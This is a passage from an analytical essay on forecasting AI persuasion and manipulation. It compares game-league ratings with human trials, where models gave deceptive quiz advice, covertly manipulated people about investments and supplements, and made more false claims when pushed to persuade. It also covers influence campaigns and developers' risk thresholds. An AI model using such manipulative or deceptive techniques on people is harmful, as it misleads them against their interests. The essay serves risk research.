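|---|---|
| None | 70.2% |
| Honest, from a person | 78.0% |
| Honest, from Claude | 82.4% |
| Deceptive, from a person | 62.4% |
| Deceptive, from Claude | 55.1% |

Claude's deceptive advice lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as people's did. In a follow-up with a different mix of questions, deceptive advice from DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, although DeepSeek was not clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders in the first experiment.

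The models' advantage shrank during the quiz. Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude promoted the wrong one then followed its advice on 60.5% of questions, down from 72.6%. There was no such loss of trust in human persuaders.

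Models faced their toughest human competition in experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on UK policy issues. The human persuaders ranged from online workers to competitive debaters, including four world champions. The best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

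| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which could be chance, and were still less persuasive than the AI.

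The models normally sent about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' typical length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The models' advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much they can write in the available time rather than from a better choice of words.

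### Candidates and ballot measures

People seem harder to persuade about a famous candidate than about a policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 US presidential election, in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages. The chatbot shifted support by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

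The effect was larger on Trump supporters, who moved almost four points towards Harris, than on Harris supporters, who moved just over two towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points. Support among sceptics for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost.

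These differences are large compared with most of the gaps between models. A forecast that a model will shift opinion by 10 points means little unless it specifies the issue and the audience. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so such a warning doesn't prevent persuasion.

### What makes a model persuasive

The most detailed evidence on the causes comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, and compared the effects of model size, training, instructions and personal data:

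| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's basic training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion predictor, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion predictor, developers' own models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |

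The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them comes from later training. By this estimate, a hundredfold increase in computing power would make a model 3.2 points more persuasive, and a developer could gain more than that from later training.

The persuasion predictor is a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor chose one. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect, possibly because much of those conversations' success depended on the specific listener or issue.

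The instruction to use facts beat every other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals, and it worked by adding claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with others. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims. The experiment with debaters provides better evidence. When the models were slowed down, their claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they learned also fell about twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation.

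When models made more claims, more of those claims were false. Instructing GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a model that combined every persuasive feature would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and those of initial opponents by 26.5, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and Lin's, told Scientific American that a model "has to start grasping at straws" when it runs out of accurate evidence.

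The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. But participants were poor at detecting false claims. In the later experiments with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

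Researchers disagree about whether personal data makes a model more persuasive. In the debates of Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 had a clear lead when it had personal data and an uncertain one when it didn't. In the much larger 2025 study, personal data added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger study's result on tailoring is similar, but its conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. That study deserves the most weight because it is the largest, although a model that had read years of someone's messages might gain more from them than these models did from a short profile.

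### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

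The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and got extra signatures mainly from people who did.

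Neither correlation is precise. With 15 combinations, the 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. But the experiment does show that persuasion has more than one outcome, so a forecaster who found that Werewolf ratings predicted changes of opinion would still have to check whether the ratings also predicted actions.

Models can also beat professionals at getting people to act. In the last of the experiments with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The sums were tiny, so the result may not hold for a gift of £500 or a vote.

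The effects of a single conversation fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, Claude no longer had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. People may talk to the same chatbot every day, but none of these trials tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

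### Trials of manipulation

Most of these trials measured persuasion without distinguishing fair from unfair methods. The deceptive half of the quiz experiment is an exception, because the persuader steered people away from answers that were known to be right. Akbulut and colleagues set out to test manipulation in more realistic decisions. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of health supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly promoting one side. The control group read cards with equally one-sided arguments, so the trial measured the model's effect beyond that of ordinary biased material.

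The participants also faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences. They could give up part of their bonus to support a campaign group, invest it in a fund, or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The researchers revealed afterwards that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

Gemini changed minds most effectively in finance, less so in policy and least in health. When it was not told to manipulate, people who talked to it about supplements were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made the model duller. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, so the comparison between topics is not quite fair.

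Instructing Gemini to manipulate people helped it strengthen their views on investments and reverse their preferences about supplements, but had no detectable effect on any of the policy outcomes. Participants changed less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. A clumsy appeal to guilt may put people off, or Gemini may have resorted to guilt when it was already failing.

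Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google used the same method for the manipulation results it published with Gemini 3 Pro, so even a developer's own test of one model can produce different results depending on the subject and the country.

### What wins games and what changes minds

In the persuasion trials, the most effective way to change minds was to make many checkable claims. A werewolf player can't easily do this, because the relevant facts are about the game and most true ones would help the village. False claims are risky because other players can check them against the record of the game. Participants in a persuasion trial have no such record and seldom catch a false statistic.

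Playing the villagers' side is closer to what works in the trials, because the seer in Werewolf and the detective in Mini-Mafia have true information and must get others to act on it. Forecasters who look only at how well a model plays the evil side may therefore miss the results most relevant to ordinary persuasion. Evil-side results are still the more natural evidence for forecasting deception.

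Games also limit how much and how quickly a model can write, which is the models' greatest advantage. Players usually speak in turn or for a limited time, and a model that has to pass as human must write at a human pace, as GRAIL did in Avalon. In the trials, a similar restriction eliminated the models' lead over elite debaters. A model that only matches people in such a game could still be far more persuasive than they are when it can write 300 words at a time.

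Suspicion also works differently. A villager hears several rival accounts, whereas a participant in most of these trials hears only one. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. The quiz takers who caught Claude promoting a wrong answer also became harder to persuade. Knowing that the persuader is a machine seems to matter less. In the debates with GPT-4, people who thought they were facing an AI agreed with it more, perhaps because conceding a point to a machine is easier.

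Training models to persuade is effective both in games and on people outside them. The persuasion predictor works much like the training in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, except that it learned from real people's reactions instead of a language model's. Larger models also tend to do better at both persuasion and games, but general capability could explain that.

### Influence campaigns

Outside trials, a persuader first has to find an audience. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) covers OpenAI's account of two campaigns. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists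 to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

By OpenAI's account, the campaigns got their reach from false identities and other people's publications, while the model supplied text. No one could have predicted that reach from results in a hidden-role game. But OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and a more skilful one might look different.

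A rough formula shows why reach can matter more than skill:

total influence = number of people reached × average effect on each

A message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. An article that moves a million people by a tenth of a point produces five times as much total change as a chatbot that moves 2,000 people by 10 points each. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content differ far more in exposure than in persuasiveness. Their participants were also paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few strangers would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without pay.

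This obstacle may be shrinking. The same researchers cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Hundreds of millions of people also now talk to chatbots every week, so a company that controls a popular chatbot has the audience that the Russian and Iranian operators had to build.

### Models with both a game rating and a trial result

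Testing whether game results predict persuasion requires models with scores for both. None of these trials reports game ratings for its models, but a few of the same models appear in game leagues. The most useful pair is Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were in the experiments against human experts and in the two Blood on the Clocktower leagues. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently their best performer. Opus 4.6 also ranked above GPT-5.4 in Patel's league, but below it in Clocktower Radio. With only two models, a league would match the experiments' order by chance half the time.

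The other overlaps between game tests and trials on people don't help either. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the top two models at Werewolf on Game Arena in January 2026, but it was the only model in the manipulation trial by Akbulut and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most persuasive models in the Diplomacy test by Duffy and colleagues, and Grok 4.20 did well at bargaining. Both were tested in the trials against human experts, but their game results come from different games, so they can't be combined into a single ranking.

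There is thus no direct evidence on whether game ratings predict effects on people. A weak relationship would not be surprising, because Zaman and colleagues found that models' manipulation rankings barely agreed even across artificial tasks.

The missing study, which would compare models' game scores with how well they persuade people, is feasible. In the trials against human experts, about 1,000 conversations with each group of persuaders gave a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take 30 or so models, and therefore about 30,000 conversations. The 2025 study of political issues had 91,000. A harder problem is that the best models may be similarly persuasive. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 10.5 and Grok 3 9.1, and differences this small would be hard to detect with margins of 1.5 points. Including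 some old and small models would widen the range of scores, but general capability would then account for more of any correlation.

### Simulated people

Researchers could save most of this cost if a language model could play the person being persuaded. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found one obstacle. Large models tend to revise their beliefs roughly as probability theory says they should, while people often don't. One common human habit is to stay too close to the starting belief:

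new belief = χ × starting belief + (1 − χ) × belief the evidence justifies

Suppose a juror starts out 50% sure that a defendant is guilty, and the evidence justifies 80%. The juror moves to 80% if χ is 0, to 65% if χ is 0.5, and to 53% if χ is 0.9. Cheng and colleagues gave models rules of this kind and had them judge evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Large models could follow the rules from instructions alone, but small ones needed training. Small models that had practised persuading a variety of simulated judges changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that had practised only on ideal reasoners. The targets in those tests were other models, so the gain might not carry over to people.

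Simulated targets have given misleading results in both directions. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, o3 appeared much worse at persuading a scripted bot than at persuading people. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so a test without people would have overestimated its propensity to manipulate.

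The persuasion predictor was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations, and the replies it selected were then more persuasive to new participants. But it added much less persuasiveness to the developers' own models, which forecasters most need to measure, than to the open ones. A simulation of this kind could still help researchers choose which models, messages or issues to test, provided they kept checking its predictions against new people.

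## What extending the trend can and cannot show

Forecasting an effect on people from league results takes four steps: choosing a series of models, fitting a line to their ratings by release date, extending the line, and converting the projected rating into an effect on people. Patel's Clocktower league is a good test case because its results include a large recent gain and all its models played in the same pool.

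### A year beyond GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, dates the start of Astra's release to 3 September. Patel puts Astra about 430 Elo points above Opus 4.6, so the line through the two models rises by

430 × 12 / 7 ≈ 740 points a year

If the line continues, the best model of September 2027 will have a rating 740 points above Astra's. Its expected score against Astra is

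1 / (1 + 10^(−740/400)) ≈ 98.6%

This percentage looks more precise than it is, because near 100% even a large change in the rating gap barely changes it. If the 430-point gap could be off by 100 points either way, the yearly gain is between about 570 and 910 points, and the expected score is between 96.4% and 99.5%. The new model would lose one game in 28 at the low end and one in 190 at the high end.

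A league would struggle to tell these apart. If the new model's true win rate against Astra were 98.6%, it would have about a one in four chance of winning all of its first 100 games against Astra, and the results would then put no upper limit on the gap in strength. The organiser would need models of intermediate strength to play against both.

Extending the trend in a straight line is also a strong assumption. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A steady gain of 740 points a year means that each year's best model would beat the previous year's best at odds of about 71 to 1.

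### Two models and a trend

Other pairs of models give quite different rates. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, and Blanco puts it 580 points below Astra, which implies a gain of about 1,160 points a year. Comparing only Anthropic's models gives a rate below 740 points a year. Claude Opus 5.5 was available by 26 September, when McPheeters (2026) reported results for it in *StarSkirmish Bench*. It ranks below Astra in Patel's league, so Anthropic gained less than 430 points over roughly the same months.

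A least-squares line through Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Astra rises by about 900 points a year. The usual 95% interval for that slope runs from a fall of 3,600 points a year to a rise of 5,400. Both extremes are implausible, but three models are too few to estimate the slope reliably when two of them are a month apart and the later one scored 150 points lower.

The other Clocktower league suggests a much slower pace. In a snapshot that Clocktower Radio published after 1,322 games, GPT-5.2 was rated 1698 and the leader, Kimi K2.6, was rated 1747. The two models were released a little over four months apart.

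| Series | Points a year | Expected score against the last model, one year on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Astra | 740 | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 to Astra | 1,160 | 99.9% |
| Line through all three | 900 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.2 to Kimi K2.6, Clocktower Radio | 140 | 69% |

The 49-point gain from GPT-5.2 to Kimi K2.6 has a margin of error of about 120 points, so it is consistent with no progress. At the pace of improvement in Patel's league, the gain would have been about 260 points, well outside that margin. But the Clocktower Radio series ends in April, months before Astra, and much of the improvement in Patel's league may have come over the summer.

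Ending a series with the top model also tends to exaggerate progress, because the leader's rank often reflects luck as well as ability. By the time Clocktower Radio had recorded 1,560 games, Kimi K2.6 had dropped 35 points and lost first place to MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The best protection is to wait until each model has played a few hundred games, and to fit the trend to every model that set a record on its release.

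A long series can span changes in how a league runs and rates its games. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* records that the league replaced Elo with Bradley-Terry ratings on 4 April 2026. On 28 April it fixed a fault that had ended some games incorrectly when the Saint or the Mayor was poisoned. Although such changes improve the league, they make the trend harder to read unless the organiser replays the old games under the new rules.

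### A general index as the simpler predictor

A forecaster could ignore games and extend the trend in a measure of general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits its current trend line to 13 models that each set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. All 13 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year.

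This trend has already passed a small test. Epoch AI took its data on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. The trend line predicts a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166, which is within that interval.

The index also shows that a well-fitted line can forecast badly. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only about 6 points a year. Extending that line to September 2026 would have predicted a score of about 145, which is off by 21 points. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of capability, including one based on how long a task models can complete. No Clocktower league has run long enough for a similar check.

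ECI scores predict success at Clocktower fairly well. Sixteen models have both an ECI score and a rating in Clocktower Radio's 1,322-game snapshot. Counting each model once, at its higher reasoning setting, the two measures correlate at about 0.80 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.93). ECI scores correlate with win rate at about 0.68 on both the good and evil sides. The true correlations may be a little higher, because the league ran some models at low reasoning settings and their ECI scores may come from higher ones.

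Among these 16 models, each extra ECI point goes with about 27 extra rating points (95% interval 16 to 39). If ECI rises by 14 points a year, Clocktower ratings should rise by about 380 points a year. A model from a year after Astra should then score about 90% against it, well below the forecast of 98.6%.

The same rule gives a gap of about 300 points between Opus 4.6 and Astra in Patel's league, compared with the 430 he reports. It gives about 260 between GPT-5.4 and Astra, compared with 580. Skill at Clocktower may have grown faster than general capability in 2026, or Patel's harness may spread the ratings out more.

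A game is useful in a forecast only if it adds information that the ECI doesn't provide. Suppose the ECI correlates at 0.8 with game scores and at 0.6 with models' effects on people, a figure invented for this example. If game scores correlated at 0.7 with those effects, adding them to the ECI would raise the share of variation in those effects across models that a forecaster can explain from 36% to 49%. If they correlated at only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, adding them would not improve the forecast.

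The models most worth watching are those that rank differently in the game and on the ECI. Kimi K2.6 led Clocktower Radio's snapshot but is only eighth of the 16 by ECI, and it won 74% of its games as evil, the highest rate in the league. If it also proved unusually persuasive with people, that would support using the game to forecast manipulation ability. For now the most useful pair is still Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the two leagues rank differently. The ECI can't separate them either, because GPT-5.4's lead of 1.5 points is within the margin of error.

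### Where people stand on the scale

None of these projections says how a model would do against people, because no people have ratings in either league. The table shows what the 740-point projection would mean for three invented positions that human players might occupy on Patel's scale:

| Human players' rating | Astra's expected score against them | Expected score of a model 740 points above Astra |
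|---|---|---|
| 300 below Opus 4.6 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| 200 above Opus 4.6 | 79% | 99.6% |
| 600 above Opus 4.6 | 27% | 96% |

The league's results fit equally well whether people belong in the top row or the bottom row. If people belong in the top row, models passed them before 2026, and another 740 points would make no practical difference. If people belong in the bottom row, the coming year would take models from losing most games against them to winning nearly all.

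The projection also uses a fixed opponent. The 98.6% is for games against Astra, which will be a year old by September 2027. Against a rival of its own generation, the new model would win about half its games. If models improve at deceiving and at detecting deception at the same rate, each year's Demon will fool that year's village about as often as before, even though all ratings have risen.

People won't improve by hundreds of rating points a year on their own, but they may increasingly have help, because they can ask an AI model to check a suspicious offer. Blanco reports that OpenAI's models are relatively hard to fool, which is mildly encouraging. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends partly on whether people ask for a second opinion, which game ratings don't measure.

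### From rating points to changed minds

The last step of the projection is a multiplication:

gain in effect = rating gain × effect per rating point

Nobody has measured the effect per rating point, so these figures are invented to illustrate the error in the forecast. Suppose 100 extra rating points at Clocktower add half a percentage point to a model's effect on people's opinions. A gain of 740 rating points then adds 3.7 percentage points. Starting from an effect of 13 percentage points, roughly what models achieved against the human experts' audiences, the forecast for September 2027 is 16.7 percentage points.

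Now suppose that the half point could really be anything from zero to one. This is generous, since a negative value is possible too. The error in the conversion is then 100%, while an error of 100 points in a gap of 430 is 23%. When two uncertain numbers are multiplied and their errors are independent, the relative errors combine approximately as

total relative error = √(0.23² + 1.00²) ≈ 1.03

The forecast gain is 3.7 points, plus or minus 3.8. Removing all error from the league's ratings would only reduce that margin to 3.7 points, so playing thousands more games would hardly improve the forecast. Almost all the uncertainty is in how ratings relate to results with people, so testing a few dozen rated models on people would improve the forecast a great deal.

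The conversion from game scores to persuasion may not be constant. A slope estimated from old, weak models would mostly reflect the improvement from clumsy to competent messages, and it might not apply to models that all write well. The slope could also differ between opinions, donations and votes.

### Why effects on people may level off

Game ratings can keep rising without limit, but a model can shift a person's opinion only so far. Someone who already scores their support for a policy at 95 out of 100 can move only five points further towards it, and many people hold some views so firmly that no argument in a single conversation will shift them. Such firmness is probably why chatbots moved support for presidential candidates much less than opinions on unfamiliar issues.

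Readers' attention is also limited. The models seem to outperform elite debaters by writing faster and writing more, but most people need more than a minute to read a 300-word reply, and a better model can't make them read faster.

Distrust may grow with experience, as it did among the quiz takers whom Claude tried to mislead. A swindler's targets in ordinary life can also check what they hear. Akbulut and colleagues prevented this in their policy experiments by forbidding participants to leave the browser window, so that they couldn't look up the campaign groups the researchers had invented.

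The persuasion trials provide weak evidence that gains may be levelling off. In the large 2025 study of UK political issues, GPT-4.5 had an effect of 10.5 points. In the later trials on UK policies, six newer models averaged 12.9. GPT-4.5 has an ECI score of 138, while two of the six, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, have scores of 155 and 156. The effect was therefore only 2.4 points larger despite a big rise in general capability. However, the studies used different issues and participants, which alone could account for a difference of this size in either direction.

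A ceiling on persuasion would be hard to detect early. Suppose that no model can shift opinions by more than 20 points in one conversation, and that each year's progress closes half of the remaining distance. An effect of 13 points would then rise to 16.5, 18.3 and 19.1 over three years, while the straight-line forecast gives 16.7, 20.4 and 24.1. The two forecasts differ by 0.2 points after one year, far too little for a trial to detect, and by five points after three years.

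### Why effects may exceed the forecast

Training is the clearest of the other influences that could push effects above the trend line. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when researchers used a persuasion predictor to choose its replies. Llama models of that size score about 115 or 116 on the ECI, and that version of GPT-4o scores 129. The predictor therefore made up for a difference in general capability that the best models now take almost a year to cover. A developer could add such a predictor to a chatbot without changing the chatbot's rating at any game.

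Long relationships could matter even more. The effect of one conversation about policy fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months. If it faded at a steady rate, that rate was about 17% a month. Suppose someone talks to the same chatbot about the same issue every month, and each conversation adds only 4 points. The effect would build up until each month's fading cancelled each month's gain, at about

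4 / 0.17 ≈ 23 points

This total is nearly twice the effect of a single conversation in the trials, even though each conversation is less than a third as persuasive. We don't know whether effects add up like this. People might grow bored or suspicious, or they might come to trust the chatbot more. A hidden-role game that ends after an evening can't show which would happen.

Studies also disagree about how much personal data helps AI persuade people, so a forecast that extends the trend could be wrong. Akbulut and colleagues contrast the small effects in the 2025 study with 2024 work by Matz and colleagues, in which messages an AI model tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The results may differ because the studies defined personalisation differently.

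Total influence also depends on how many people a model talks to, which a Clocktower rating does not measure. Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiment to detect low-level harm partly because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known prediction about AI persuasion in a post on 25 October 2023. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people at general intelligence, and added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

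By May 2026, within three years of the post, models were changing more minds in text conversations than world-champion debaters were, which on one reading is superhuman persuasion. On a stricter reading it isn't, because the lead disappeared when researchers made the models write at a human length and speed. The claim that persuasion would come "well before" general intelligence is less well supported. The record on the ECI rose from 126 at the time of the post to 166 with Astra, so the models that out-persuaded debaters belonged to a generation that was also improving rapidly at mathematics and programming. The post gave no date or measure for its prediction of strange outcomes, which makes that prediction very hard to disprove.

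The later Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* discusses whether AI could change someone's mind by accident. Hidden-role games provide no evidence about this because every player is trying to influence the others.

Researchers seem to have underestimated how soon a program would play full-press Diplomacy well. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a post from the day of Cicero's release in November 2022, quotes Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind from February 2021. Bachrach said that the game would require progress in how programs understand other minds and communicate their goals and plans, and that "these are early days". Cicero reached human level 21 months later. Bachrach was partly right about what was needed, since the link between messages and planned moves was central to Cicero's design. But Cicero evaluated a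 message's effect only on the current turn, so it needed less understanding of other minds than he might have expected.

The reactions to Cicero show the opposite mistake of reading too much into a game result. The post quotes Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, who was most impressed by Cicero's ability to "communicate with empathy and build rapport", and repeats Meta's statement that players often preferred working with Cicero to working with people. When researchers later compared messages with orders, they found that Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded about half as often as human players' attempts, although the players in those games knew a machine was taking part. The post even described no-press Diplomacy as already solved in 2020, until a reader objected that the paper in question did not claim human-level play.

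In 2022, some observers expected a more general model to match Cicero at Diplomacy within a year or two, without needing such a complex system. Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose models playing full-press Diplomacy in 2025, slightly later than that forecast. They tested these models against other models, so it is still unknown whether any of them plays at a human level.

The post also mentions questions about Diplomacy on Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where users forecast events. Questions about games suit these sites because a league table can settle them, but questions about persuasion are much harder to write. Scoring Altman's prediction would require specifying the issue, the audience, the human competition and whether the model may write faster than a person can. On current results, the rule about writing speed alone would decide the answer. An accurate record of forecasting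 game results would also offer little reassurance, since Cicero's success came as a surprise and still showed little about how persuasive it was.

### Manipulation in developers' risk frameworks

Forecasts like these can inform decisions because developers' risk frameworks set capability thresholds that are meant to trigger extra precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The definition contains no number, so even a perfect forecast that a model will shift opinions by 17 points would not settle whether the model crosses the threshold.

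The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes the threshold, listed under misuse risks alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, praises several of the changes but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

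Google has developed new evaluations with human participants to test for this threshold, a representative told Axios. Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind the results Google released with Gemini 3 Pro. The method measures changes in belief, changes in behaviour and the frequency of manipulative techniques. It does not use Werewolf ratings, although Google also runs a Werewolf league and Kelly recommends the game as a safe way to probe deception.

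Akbulut and colleagues looked for an easier substitute for a trial in the frequency of manipulative techniques, which a developer could measure from transcripts before release, but it was not a consistent guide to the effect on people. A game rating would have to be shown to be a consistent guide to that effect before it could replace a trial. It is also less direct evidence, since the transcripts at least came from the conversations in which people changed their minds.

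Trials on people don't reach the threshold either, because their participants risked no more than a bonus of a few pounds. Going from those trials to someone's life savings is also an extrapolation, though a shorter one than going from Clocktower games.

In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It still investigates influence campaigns that use its products, but only after they have begun. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a "High" level of capability in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 was also one of the six models that out-persuaded elite debaters, but the framework no longer has a capability level for persuasion against which to assess that result.
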